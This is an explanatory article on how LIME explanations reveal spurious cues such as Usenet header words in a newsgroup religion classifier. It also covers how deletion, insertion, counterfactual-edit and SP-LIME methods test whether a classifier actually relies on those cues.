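The line is probably missing from the Christian posts because the group was moderated. *Electric Mystic* (Strangelove, 1993), a guide to religious discussion groups from March of that year, lists soc.religion.christian as moderated and gives its moderator, Charles Hedrick, an address at rutgers.edu. A writer's news server publishes a message to an unmoderated group directly. *Moderated Newsgroups FAQ* (McKeon, 1996) explains that if the group is moderated, the server emails the message to the moderator, who decides whether to post it. *Netnews Article Format* (Murchison, 2009) defines the posting host as the machine from which a news server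 received the article. A message to the Christian group would therefore have entered Usenet through the moderator's system, and if that system didn't add the line, hardly any post in the group would have it.

No source says outright that this happened, but it would also explain why "Rutgers" counts so strongly toward Christianity. If it's right, "Posting" mainly indicates whether a message went through a moderator. A devout Christian who wrote to an unmoderated group could easily have had that line in the message's header.

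Boyd-Graber's lecture slides, *Interpretability*, illustrate the problem with an invented email. Its subject line is "Christianity is the answer", and its text calls Christianity the one true religion. But it has a posting-host line and its sender is "Keith Richards", both of which are strong signs of atheism in the training data.

### What remains without the headers

The scikit-learn developers had warned about header words years earlier, and their loading function can remove the headers. Ribeiro and colleagues report that this isn't enough, because even without headers their classifier used the names of frequent posters, which remain in signatures and quotations.

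"Keith" is the standard example. In an interview for Data Skeptic's *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME*, Ribeiro said that the name occurs in 12% of the atheism posts, and that by coincidence nobody called Keith posted to the Christianity group. Taking 12% of the 480 training posts gives about 58. A rule based on "Keith" alone would therefore classify about 61% of the training posts correctly, only five points better than always answering "Christianity". (Boyd-Graber's slides mention a cue that occurs in 11% of *all* training examples, always under atheism. If that cue is "Keith", the two figures disagree, since 11% of all the training posts would be about 119.)

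The name "Keith" is a weaker cue than "Posting", but a classifier can combine many weak cues. In *LIME(Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanation) basic example*, a rerun of the tutorial with the headers left in, the explanation of document 77 starts with "Posting" (−0.118), "Host" (−0.096) and "NNTP" (−0.082), followed by "Re" (−0.071) and "Keith" (−0.065). The forest is far more confident about this post than about document 83, on evidence that is no better, and gives Christianity a probability of only 0.138.

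Ribeiro argued in the interview that such cues are easy to miss even in a linear model, whose weights anyone can read, because the vocabulary is very large and the list also contains words that make sense, such as "Christianity". People might find an obvious case like "Keith" by looking carefully at the data, but he thought they would miss subtler ones.

A second tutorial for the package trains a naive Bayes classifier on all 20 newsgroups, with the headers left in. LIME's explanation of document 1340, an atheism post that the classifier labels correctly, shows good and bad evidence closely mixed. Positive weights here favour atheism, the reverse of document 83. The three positive words are "Caused" (0.266), "Rice" (0.137) and "Genocide" (0.135). The three negative words are "owlnet" (−0.093), "certainty" (−0.088) and "Semitic" (−0.086).

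In *Interpretable Machine Learning with LIME*, Arteaga reproduces the start of the post, which shows where most of these words come from. The subject line is "Re: Genocide is Caused by Theism: Evidence?", the sender's address ends in owlnet.rice.edu, and the organisation is Rice University. "Genocide" and "Caused" come from a subject line that indicates the topic, while "Rice" and "owlnet" show only where the writer had an account.

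"Rice" counts for atheism and "owlnet" against it, even though both refer to the same university, possibly because "Rice" is also a surname. Ross and colleagues reproduce a post by a Fred Rice, and if he wrote often to the atheism group, the classifier could have learned "Rice" from his name and then applied it to the university. None of the sources confirms this.

The tutorial then strips headers, signatures and quotations from the posts and retrains the classifier. This removes "Rice" and "owlnet" from document 1340, but also its subject line. The classifier now labels the post as Christian, and atheism isn't among its top two guesses. The tutorial questions whether a reasonable classifier could place the post in the atheism group from the little text left, and whether the stripped dataset is still useful. The earlier, correct label had depended partly on bad evidence, but removing the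 whole header also removed good evidence.

### When is a header word spurious?

Whether a word is spurious depends on the task. Suppose an archivist wants to return unlabelled messages from 1993 to their newsgroups. "Posting" is good evidence for this task because it separates the two groups in both the training posts and the later test posts, even though the reason is technical. "Keith" is also good evidence, as long as Keith keeps posting to the same group.

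In the Data Skeptic interview, Ribeiro said that people usually present the newsgroup collection as a test of learning how people talk about Christianity or atheism. The word "Posting" is spurious for that task because it has no connection to either topic, and there is no reason to expect it to separate sermons from sceptical essays outside the collection.

Murchison's 2009 standard for Usenet messages introduced a header called Injection-Info, which should remove the need for servers that use it to send NNTP-Posting-Host. If a server stopped sending the older header, its atheist posts would lose the capitalised word "Posting", and a classifier trained on the 1993 messages would have one fewer cue for labelling them atheist.

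The words in a message's subject line are fair evidence of its topic, but the sender's name, university and email address are not. The stripping option removes text based on where it appears in the message, so it removes some useful words and leaves some spurious ones.

It is hard to tell whether some words are spurious. Ribeiro calls lower-case "god" a useful pattern that the classifiers learned, because it is more common in the atheism group. It is a spelling habit rather than a topic, but it plausibly reflects what the writer believes, and the pattern could well hold on web pages. Ross and colleagues call their network's associations of "freedom" with atheism and "friends" with Christianity debatable. LIME can show readers such words, but it can't determine whether they would be useful for classifying other text.

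The same kind of problem occurs outside Usenet. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME on classifiers for scanned documents and found that they relied on identification codes, a known bias of the collection. Like a posting host, such a code could help to classify pages from the same archive without indicating what kind of document they are. LIME revealed the codes when it hid blocks of text or squares of a grid, but often obscured them when it hid patches of similar pixels. "Posting" was easier to find in the newsgroups because LIME deletes whole words from text.

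### The test on web pages

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the classifier had learned anything about religion beyond these newsgroups. They collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity, using the DMOZ web directory and hand-compiled lists. Web pages don't have Usenet headers, and the name "Keith" is unlikely to appear on many of them. To do well on these pages, a classifier has to rely on words that also distinguish the two topics outside the newsgroups.

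"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, compared two SVMs. One was trained on the full posts, and the other on the same posts after many of the features that would not generalise had been removed by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original SVM | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned SVM | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The two classes of web page are equally large, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The original SVM classified about 939 of the 1,638 pages correctly, 120 more than expected from guessing. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, so the University of Washington post's claim that the random forest could not distinguish the two topics in the real world is slightly too strong. But the SVM misclassifies 6% of newsgroup posts and 43% of web pages, so it is not much use for detecting religious topics.

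The paper doesn't break the web errors down by class. The word counts suggest that the original SVM would label too many pages Christian, because web pages lack the header line that marks so many atheist posts. If so, its accuracy would be much lower on atheist pages than on Christian ones.

Cleaning the training data lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on the newsgroup posts and raised it by 11.7 points on the web pages. Choosing between the two SVMs by newsgroup test accuracy would therefore have meant picking the one that did worse on the web pages. The 5.4-point drop may seem small given how prominent the header words are in the explanations. The likely reason is that many posts contain several cues, so a classifier that relies heavily on one word can shift weight to others when it is retrained without that word.

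The comparison is also the best evidence that the suspicious words hurt the classifier and didn't just look bad to a human reader. The SVM trained without the suspicious features does better on outside text than the one trained with them. However, the comparison covers only one pair of classifiers and one set of web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues also removed many features together, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing "Posting" and how much from removing names or other features.

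The cleaned SVM is still 19.6 points less accurate on web pages than on newsgroup posts. Some of this gap probably comes from spurious words that the cleaning missed, since Ribeiro and colleagues say they removed many such features, not all. But a classifier without any spurious words would probably lose accuracy too. Newsgroup posts are mostly replies in an argument, while a church's website might give service times and an atheist organisation's might advertise a conference. A word that is a valid sign of atheism in a 1993 debate may not occur on such pages. This kind of dataset shift doesn't depend on spurious words, so deleting more words from the training posts would not fix it.

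The four accuracies don't show how much each of these two causes contributes. It would help to train the same type of SVM on some of the web pages and test it on the rest, but the paper doesn't report such a test. If that SVM reached 90%, the pages would clearly contain enough evidence, and the fault would lie in what the SVM learns from the newsgroup posts. If it reached only 75%, most of the remaining gap would come from the pages being hard to classify.

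Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) used the same set-up in *FIND* to study classifiers on test data that differ from their training data. They trained neural networks on the two newsgroups and tested them on both newsgroup posts and a "Religion" dataset. Their Religion set has 1,819 texts, 181 more than the 2016 paper describes, so accuracies from the two papers are not directly comparable.

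## How can one confirm that a highlighted word drives the prediction?

A LIME weight describes the surrogate model, so it is reasonable to treat it as a hypothesis about the classifier. If the classifier relies on "Posting", then removing the word from an atheist's post should raise the predicted probability of Christianity, and adding it to a Christian's post should lower that probability. Anyone who can run the classifier can check both effects.

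### Deleting the word

The tutorial for the LIME package includes a deletion test on document 83, the atheist post whose explanation consists mostly of header words. The weights of "Posting" and "Host" add up to −0.29, so deleting them should raise the probability of Christianity from 0.414 to about 0.70. It rose to 0.684, and the forest now labelled the post as Christian, although the writer's argument hadn't changed.

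LIME could have failed this test because its weights average over thousands of copies of the post, while the test uses the single copy that lacks only "Posting" and "Host". If the post has 100 distinct words, the chance that LIME's sample included that copy is only about 1%.

The tutorial set the TF-IDF values of the two words to zero instead of editing the post. This left the other values unchanged, whereas deleting the words from the text would make the software rescale them. The difference is probably small for two words, but editing the text is safer because the classifier receives text in normal use.

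Deleting any two words might move the output a little, so the change of 0.27 also needs a baseline. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) reports experiments on 4,963 test posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection. The experiments deleted up to 50 words from each post, in the order of relevance assigned by an explanation method, and compared the results with random deletion. For document 83, one could delete a random pair of words from the original post and repeat this a few hundred times. If the output rarely moved by more than 0.02, the 0.27 change from deleting "Posting" and "Host" would clearly be unusual.

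Deleting a word can produce text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the text is broken rather than because the word is gone. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, 2020) measured how far deletions move a text from ordinary writing, using language models' numerical representations of text. Texts with words removed were at a distance of 8.6 from ordinary text, compared with 4.1 for texts with a whole sentence removed.

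A simple way to test "Posting" is to delete the whole NNTP-Posting-Host line, because deleting only the word leaves a header that no real post would have. More than half of the atheist training posts don't contain "Posting", so a post without the line looks normal.

Words in the middle of a sentence are harder to remove cleanly. Some researchers replace them with plausible alternatives from BERT, a language model that can guess a missing word from its context. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found a serious flaw in this approach. In the phrase "a good stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 98%, so it nearly always replaces the word with itself, and the word's measured importance is close to zero. The importance stayed close to zero even when they randomised the classifier's weights. "Posting" would probably also score close to zero, because BERT could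 easily guess it from "NNTP" and "Host" on either side.

Pham and colleagues also found that tests tend to give higher scores to explanations that alter text in the same way. On film reviews, deletion-based explanations did best when the test deleted words, and replacement-based explanations did best when the test replaced them. LIME deletes words by default, so a deletion test can check its estimate of what deleting them does, but can't show that deletion was the right change to make.

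### When two words do the same job

Even when the edited text looks normal, a word's LIME weight can differ from the effect of deleting it, as in the earlier pair of rules about "NNTP" and "Posting". A simplified version of those rules shows why. Classifier A gives atheism a probability of 0.9 if both words are present, and classifier B does so if at least one is. Otherwise, each gives it 0.3.

| NNTP | Posting | Classifier A (needs both) | Classifier B (needs either) |
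|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| present | deleted | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| deleted | present | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| deleted | deleted | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For simplicity, suppose the four rows count equally in the linear fit. The weight of "Posting" is then the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For classifier A, this is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 − 0.3 = 0.3. For classifier B, it is 0.9 − (0.9 + 0.3)/2, which is also 0.3. The weight of "NNTP" is also 0.3 for both classifiers.

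Deleting "Posting" from the full post lowers classifier A's output by 0.6 but doesn't change classifier B's. Deleting both words lowers each classifier's output by 0.6, which is the sum of the two weights.

The two measures average over different situations. Adding "Posting" to a text changes classifier A's output by 0.6 if "NNTP" is present and by 0 if it is absent, and the weight of 0.3 is the average of the two. For classifier B, the change is 0 if "NNTP" is present and 0.6 if it is absent, which gives the same average. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) treats both measures as weighted averages of a word's effects across different sets of other words. A single deletion puts all the weight on the complete document, while the linear fit here gives every set the same weight, as the Banzhaf value from game theory does.

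Single deletion depends on only two of the classifier's outputs, so an odd result for either one directly affects the score. The paper proves that, among the averages that treat all words alike, single deletion has the highest worst-case sensitivity to changes in the outputs and the Banzhaf value has the lowest.

LIME's default settings don't weight the four rows equally. Mardaoui and Garreau's formula would give each word in a long post about 0.38 for classifier A and 0.22 for classifier B, so the sums no longer match the joint effect exactly.

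The surrogate's estimate for the original post, which the LIME package reports, can hint at how the highlighted words interact. In the simple version with equal rows, the estimate is 0.75 for classifier A and 1.05 for classifier B, while both classifiers output 0.9. An estimate that is too high suggests that either word can replace the other, and one that is too low suggests that the words affect the prediction only together. R² doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it is two thirds in both.

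This redundancy seems to be common. When Pham and colleagues deleted single words from the inputs of BERT classifiers, accuracy barely fell. It is therefore better to delete related words together as well as one at a time. The tutorial removed two header words from document 83 at once but left "NNTP" in place. Based on the LIME weights, removing all three words should bring the probability of Christianity to about 0.80.

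### Inserting the word into other documents

Deleting a word shows whether a prediction depends on it in a document that already contains it. One can also add the word to documents that lack it. For the newsgroup classifier, one could add an NNTP-Posting-Host line to the 396 Christian test posts that don't contain "Posting" and count how many the classifier then labels as atheism.

The line also contains the name of a computer, and a name ending in "caltech.edu" may itself be a cue for atheism, so it would be sensible to try several names, including some that never occur in the training posts. Adding a different, meaningless header line to the same posts would show how much of the change comes from making the header longer.

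*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) uses necessity and sufficiency to separate the two kinds of evidence. A word is necessary for a prediction to the extent that changing it changes the prediction. It is sufficient to the extent that putting it into similar texts produces the prediction. When a hate speech detector flags "I hate women", the word "women" should be highly necessary, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, but it should have low sufficiency, because most sentences that mention women aren't hateful.

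They estimated sufficiency by keeping the word and rewriting random parts of the rest with a language model. They trained that model only on non-hateful posts, because otherwise it might have written something hateful around the word "Muslims", which the detector would have been right to flag. They applied the method to six BERT classifiers, using short, plainly hateful sentences about women and Muslims. The classifier below learned to detect hate speech from Twitter posts.

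| Measure | "women" | "Muslims" |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Sufficiency | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| Average LIME weight | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| Neutral or supportive sentences labelled hateful | 2% | 78% |

The classifier labelled 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims as hateful. Sufficiency was a clear sign of this problem, but necessity was almost the same for the two words, and the LIME weight was slightly higher for the wrong one. Across all six classifiers, high sufficiency went fairly consistently with frequent mislabelling. Sufficiency was 0.74 or more in five of the twelve combinations of classifier and word, and in those five the classifier mislabelled at least 78% of the harmless sentences. In the other seven, it mislabelled at most 42%.

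The LIME weights vary so much between sentences that the ranking of their averages means little. Still, the averages would not have alerted anyone to the problem, and deleting words from the hateful sentences probably wouldn't have either. For a suspected spurious word, inserting it reveals more than deleting it, because the practical concern is that the word will trigger the wrong label in documents where it is irrelevant.

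### Documents where the word and the label disagree

Sometimes the collected data already contain the right test cases. If a word usually appears under one label, the useful test cases are documents that contain it but have another label. A classifier that relies on the word should misclassify unusually many of them.

Only two Christian test posts contain "Posting", which is too few to estimate an error rate. This problem is typical of the strongest spurious words, which are good shortcuts because they rarely appear in the other class.

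One can test whether the random forest relies on "Posting" by checking whether the atheist posts it mislabels mostly lack the word. About 140 of the 319 atheist test posts contain "Posting", and the forest mislabelled 66 of the 319. If its mistakes had nothing to do with the word, about 29 of the 66 should contain it. If nearly all 66 lacked it, that would be good evidence of reliance, although not proof, because posts without the word may also differ in other ways, such as coming from other universities or from people who write differently.

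When exceptions to a word's usual label are too rare, one can write them. Román Jaimes (2025) did this for natural language inference (NLI) in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*. An NLI classifier labels a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise contradicts it, and "neutral" otherwise. In the Stanford NLI collection, the phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in hypotheses, always with the label "contradiction".

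Román Jaimes used a language model to edit premises so that the true label changed while the hypothesis, with its suspicious phrase, stayed the same. For example, the hypothesis "The boys are outside" follows from a premise about boys playing outdoors, but not after an edit that puts their trampoline inside. A classifier that relies on the hypothesis alone must get either the original or the edited pair wrong. A small neural network with 89.4% accuracy on the original task got both pairs right in only 63.5% of cases. Some failures may have occurred because the edited premises were harder, so this score is weaker evidence about any one phrase than a direct insertion test.

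### Correlation in the data and reliance by the model

Word counts alone can't show whether a classifier relies on a word. A common measure of association is the odds ratio, which is the odds of a label when the word is present divided by the odds when it is absent. For "Posting" and atheism in the training posts, it is (231/2) ÷ (249/597), or about 277. Because this ratio is calculated only from the posts and their labels, it would be just as high if the classifier ignored headers.

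Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, present an automatic procedure that first looks for correlations and then tests whether a classifier uses them. Their main example is MNLI, another NLI collection. UNMASK has four stages before any attempt to repair the classifier:

1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for "never" or "not" in the hypothesis. On MNLI it suggested 625 patterns, of which 172 remained after the removal of duplicates and faulty code.
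2. The software tests each pattern's association with each label on 70% of the examples and repeats the test on the other 30%. It allows for the large number of tests and keeps the ten best patterns that pass both times.
3. A screening step looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different true label. It checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label more often for them than for examples without the pattern.
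4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the true label. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model judges the label independently. The pattern passes if the edits significantly lower the probability of the associated label, by more than 3 percentage points on average.

One edit changes a hypothesis about temples in Nepal. In the original, "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" may take the pagoda form because "no one knows" the style. In the edited version, the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". The edit removes the words "neither" and "no", but the hypothesis still contradicts the premise. A classifier that understands the sentences should give much the same answer to both versions.

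Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type that was trained more extensively. They confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and reached the same verdicts in three separate training runs. The table shows five of the patterns, and its shifts appear to be BERT's, because RoBERTa's were below 3 points for the patterns that only BERT used.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Mean shift after editing (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
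|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | confirmed | confirmed |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | confirmed | confirmed |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | confirmed | not confirmed |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | confirmed | not confirmed |
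| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | not confirmed | not confirmed |

The odds ratio is a poor guide to what the classifiers use. The pattern with the largest shift has one of the smaller odds ratios, probably in part because it occurs in many more examples than the others. Two classifiers trained on the same data also rely on different patterns, and analyzing the data alone could not reveal this difference.

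The screening step, a comparison of examples where pattern and label disagree, ruled out none of the ten patterns for either classifier. The edits ruled out one for BERT and four for RoBERTa. A high error rate on examples where pattern and label disagree is a reason to investigate a pattern, but something else in the examples may be causing the errors.

It seems unresolved whether either classifier uses the pattern with the strongest correlation. Ravuru and Srivastava interpret the result as showing that neither does, but they had only 27 edited pairs, compared with 421 for negation. BERT's mean shift of −7.4 points was larger than the shifts of two patterns that passed, but with so few pairs it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.113). By their own calculation, the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The evidence that RoBERTa ignores the third pattern in the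 table is much better, since 78 pairs showed almost no effect.

### What the edits measure

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the procedure on two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, using BERT. For each collection, the ten patterns were lists of words such as "terrible" or "excellent". Only five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB had enough examples to test, and the edits confirmed none of them. The mean shift was 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 points on IMDB.

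Each edit had to preserve the true label, so a bad review still had to express a bad opinion in other words. The result shows that BERT does not need words like "terrible" if the meaning stays the same, not that it ignores them. Deleting "terrible", as LIME does, also deletes some of the meaning and could well change the prediction, so the two tests can disagree about a sentiment word without either being wrong. They should agree about "Posting", because removing the header line removes nothing the writer said about religion.

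The edits can also confirm that a classifier relies on a legitimate word. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments for training toxicity detectors, all ten patterns passed for both classifiers. Several were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which are plainly spurious. But the largest shift, 67 points for BERT, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which a toxicity detector should use. Testing the classifier cannot show whether a word is spurious, because that depends on the task.

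Ravuru and Srivastava applied only the first two stages to RewardBench2, a collection of prompts with preferred and rejected answers. Developers use such data to evaluate reward models, which score language models' answers. Among the safety prompts, apologetic words such as "sorry" had an odds ratio of 25.5 for the preferred answer, and a refusal phrase in reply to a request for personal information had an odds ratio of 161. In the "Focus" part, answers of more than 300 words tended to be the rejected ones. In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

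The experiment didn't include a reward model, so these results are correlations in the data. Some may not be spurious. For example, refusing to reveal someone's personal information is often the right answer, so a good reward model should score it higher.

UNMASK can only find patterns that fit in a line of code, which excludes topic and writing style. An edit may also change more than its target. The Nepal edit removed four of the ten patterns at once, so Ravuru and Srivastava describe the measured shift as an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes. Similarly, deleting the whole NNTP-Posting-Host line can show that the classifier uses the line, but not which of its words matter most.

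More worryingly, some edits may change the true label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the NLI edits and judged that five had changed it, usually by softening a claim, as when "never" became "rarely". If a tenth of the edits changed the label, even a perfect classifier could show a drop of up to 10 points, which is larger than several of the confirmed shifts. However, the five cases were borderline, and RoBERTa's output hardly changed when it received the same edits as BERT for three of the contradiction patterns, so changed labels are unlikely to explain BERT's shifts on those three.

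## How does one get from single documents to a verdict on the whole classifier?

A deletion test can confirm that the random forest relied on "Posting" and "Host" for document 83, but it doesn't show how the forest treats the other 716 test posts. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a word can matter a lot for one document and little for the classifier as a whole, or the other way round.

Reading a few more explanations may not be enough, because LIME can only list words that a post contains, and only about 140 of the 717 test posts contain "Posting". Someone who reads the explanations of six random test posts has about a 27% chance of getting none that contain the word. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviews 15 studies in which people used explanations to repair language models, five of them on 20 Newsgroups. It describes the effort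 of inspecting explanations one at a time as a limitation of the approach.

Reading the classifier's mistakes without explanations doesn't work well either. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a study by Groce and others whose participants looked at many mistakes on the newsgroup data without noticing its serious problems.

### How SP-LIME chooses documents

Ribeiro and colleagues propose SP-LIME, where SP stands for "submodular pick". The user sets a budget *B*, the number of explanations they are willing to read, and SP-LIME picks *B* documents whose explanations together cover the words the classifier uses most.

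SP-LIME first runs LIME on every document in a collection and records the results in a matrix *W* with one row per document and one column per word. The entry *W*ᵢⱼ is the absolute value of word *j*'s LIME weight in document *i*, or zero if the word isn't in the explanation. With ten-word explanations, the 717 test posts would give a matrix with thousands of columns but at most 7,170 non-zero entries.

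Next, SP-LIME calculates an importance for each word by adding up its column and taking the square root:

*I*ⱼ = √(Σᵢ *W*ᵢⱼ)

The coverage of a set of documents *V* is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations:

*c*(*V*) = the sum of *I*ⱼ over every word *j* with *W*ᵢⱼ > 0 for some document *i* in *V*

Each word counts once, however many of the chosen explanations include it. Take three documents with two-word explanations.

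| | Posting | Host | God | Rutgers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Document B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Document C | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Sum | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Importance | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Suppose the user has time to read two documents. A and B each cover "Posting" and "Host", for a coverage of 1.06, while C, which contains "Rutgers", has a coverage of 0.51. SP-LIME starts with A, though B would do equally well. Adding B would then gain nothing, because A already covers both of its words, whereas adding C gains 0.51, so SP-LIME shows A and C. A user who chose the documents with the largest weights would read A and B and miss "Rutgers".

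Finding the best set exactly is impractical for a real collection, since there are about 185 trillion ways to choose six posts out of 717. SP-LIME instead uses a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the document that increases coverage most. Choosing six posts this way takes only a few thousand comparisons.

The greedy algorithm doesn't always pick the best set of documents. Suppose six words are equally important, and the explanations of three documents list words 1 to 3, words 4 to 6, and words 2 to 5. If the algorithm can pick only two documents, it starts with the third, which covers four words, and either of the others then adds only one more. The first two documents together cover all six.

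However, the greedy algorithm always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. This is because coverage never decreases as documents are added and is submodular, which means that a document adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set within it. In the six-word example, the algorithm reached 83%. The guarantee applies only to coverage, not to whether a reader will recognise a spurious word on seeing it.

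### What the importance score rewards

The square root reduces the advantage of the most heavily used words. Suppose "Posting" has a weight of 0.15 in 140 posts and "the" has a weight of 0.01 in 500. The sums are 21 and 5, so "Posting" has about four times the total weight, but its importance is only about twice as large (4.6 against 2.2). This gives less prominent words, including minor spurious ones, more relative importance. It also amplifies noise, because LIME sometimes lists words like "the", and their tiny weights add up over hundreds of posts.

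Coverage also ignores the size of a word's weight in the chosen document. A post in which "Posting" barely affects the label covers the word as fully as a post in which "Posting" decides the label. It would be sensible to look up the highest-ranked words in the matrix as well as reading the documents that SP-LIME picks.

Later papers describe the formula differently. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) leaves out the square root, and *NormLime* (2019), which proposes another way to combine local explanations, describes the score as an L2 norm, the square root of the sum of *squared* weights. A word with a weight of 0.01 in each of 100 documents is as important as a word with a weight of 1 in a single document under the 2016 formula, but only a tenth as important under an L2 norm.

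The main practical drawback of SP-LIME is that it needs an explanation for every document before it can pick any. At three seconds each, the 717 test posts would take about 36 minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes per image for a large image classifier, so 717 images would take five days. They also left open how to calculate importance for images, because patches from different pictures don't share a column as two occurrences of "Posting" do.

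### Tests with simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues first used programs that imitate users to test whether explanations lead to correct decisions about trust. The classifiers had to label 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews as positive or negative.

One experiment tested trust in single predictions. The researchers randomly labeled a quarter of all features untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed when those features were removed from the review. The simulated user knew which features were untrustworthy but saw only a ten-word explanation. With LIME, the user subtracted the weights of any untrustworthy words in the explanation and distrusted the prediction if this changed the surrogate model's prediction.

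LIME's F-scores for identifying trustworthy predictions ranged from 91.8 to 96.7 (out of 100) across four types of classifier and both sets of reviews. Parzen, which approximates the classifier globally and ranks words by the gradient of the approximation, came closest, with scores from 81.7 to 94.3. A greedy method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes scored between 45.0 and 58.1, and explanations made of random words scored about 14.

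The two lowest results exaggerate LIME's advantage. Greedy and random explanations have no weights to subtract, so the simulated user distrusted a prediction if even one untrustworthy word appeared. Ten random words include at least one untrustworthy word about 94% of the time, so with random explanations the user trusted almost no predictions. Parzen is the fairer comparison because the user applied the same rule to it as to LIME. On random forests, LIME beat Parzen by only two points.

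The test also suits LIME, as deletion tests tend to, because it defines an untrustworthy prediction by removing words. The simulated user doesn't have to work out whether a word is spurious, as a real reader must.

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran an experiment on choosing between classifiers, in which they added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature occurred in 20% of the reviews of one class and 10% of the other, so it was mildly useful. In the test data, it occurred in 10% of both classes and was useless. They then trained pairs of small random forests until they found two whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. With 320 validation reviews, one extra error changes the accuracy by 0.3 points, so the two forests must have made the same number of validation errors and could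 not be ranked by validation accuracy.

The simulated user read *B* explanations for each forest and noted any artificial features. It then estimated how many validation predictions depended on those features and chose the forest with fewer such predictions. Over 800 runs, LIME led to the right choice more often than the greedy method at every value of *B*. Choosing the documents with SP-LIME worked better than choosing them at random, especially when the user saw only a few. This second comparison is the best evidence for SP-LIME, because the artificial features were weak and a few randomly chosen explanations could easily miss some of them.

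### Can people choose the better classifier?

Ribeiro and colleagues then gave a similar choice to crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts. The workers compared the original newsgroup SVM with the cleaned one, which does worse on newsgroup posts and better on web pages. Each worker saw six posts, with six-word explanations for the two classifiers side by side, and said which classifier would perform better in the real world.

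There were four settings with 100 workers each, combining either LIME or greedy explanations with posts chosen either at random or by the submodular pick. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* reports that with LIME explanations, 89% of workers chose the cleaned classifier when the submodular pick selected the posts (SP-LIME), and 75% did when the posts were random. Fewer workers chose correctly with greedy explanations under both kinds of selection. Most workers said they based their choice on which classifier used more meaningful words.

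The 14-point difference is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Both LIME groups did much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

No group worked without explanations. Workers who saw only the posts and the predicted labels would probably have done little better than guessing, but this wasn't tested. A group that saw random words highlighted would have been more informative, because it would have shown how much the choice of words helped.

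The pair of classifiers also made the task easy. The cleaning had removed many words that look odd to a reader, so choosing the classifier with the sensible words was bound to be a good rule. That rule could fail for another pair if a poor classifier used plausible words, or if a good one used words whose relevance wasn't obvious. All 400 workers judged the same pair, so the large sample is good evidence of how people vary but doesn't show whether the result holds for other classifiers.

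In a follow-up task, other crowd workers deleted suspicious words and the classifier improved, again more with SP-LIME than with random posts.

### The husky and the wolf

For the other well-known human test, which used images, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In the training photographs, the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

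Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same images.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
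|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The increase from 12 to 25 is large, and three independent evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned the background. The effect on trust is smaller than people sometimes suggest, because 17 of the 27 students didn't trust the classifier at the start. The experiment also had no control group that answered twice without seeing explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, especially because the experimenters had chosen two errors that pointed to it.

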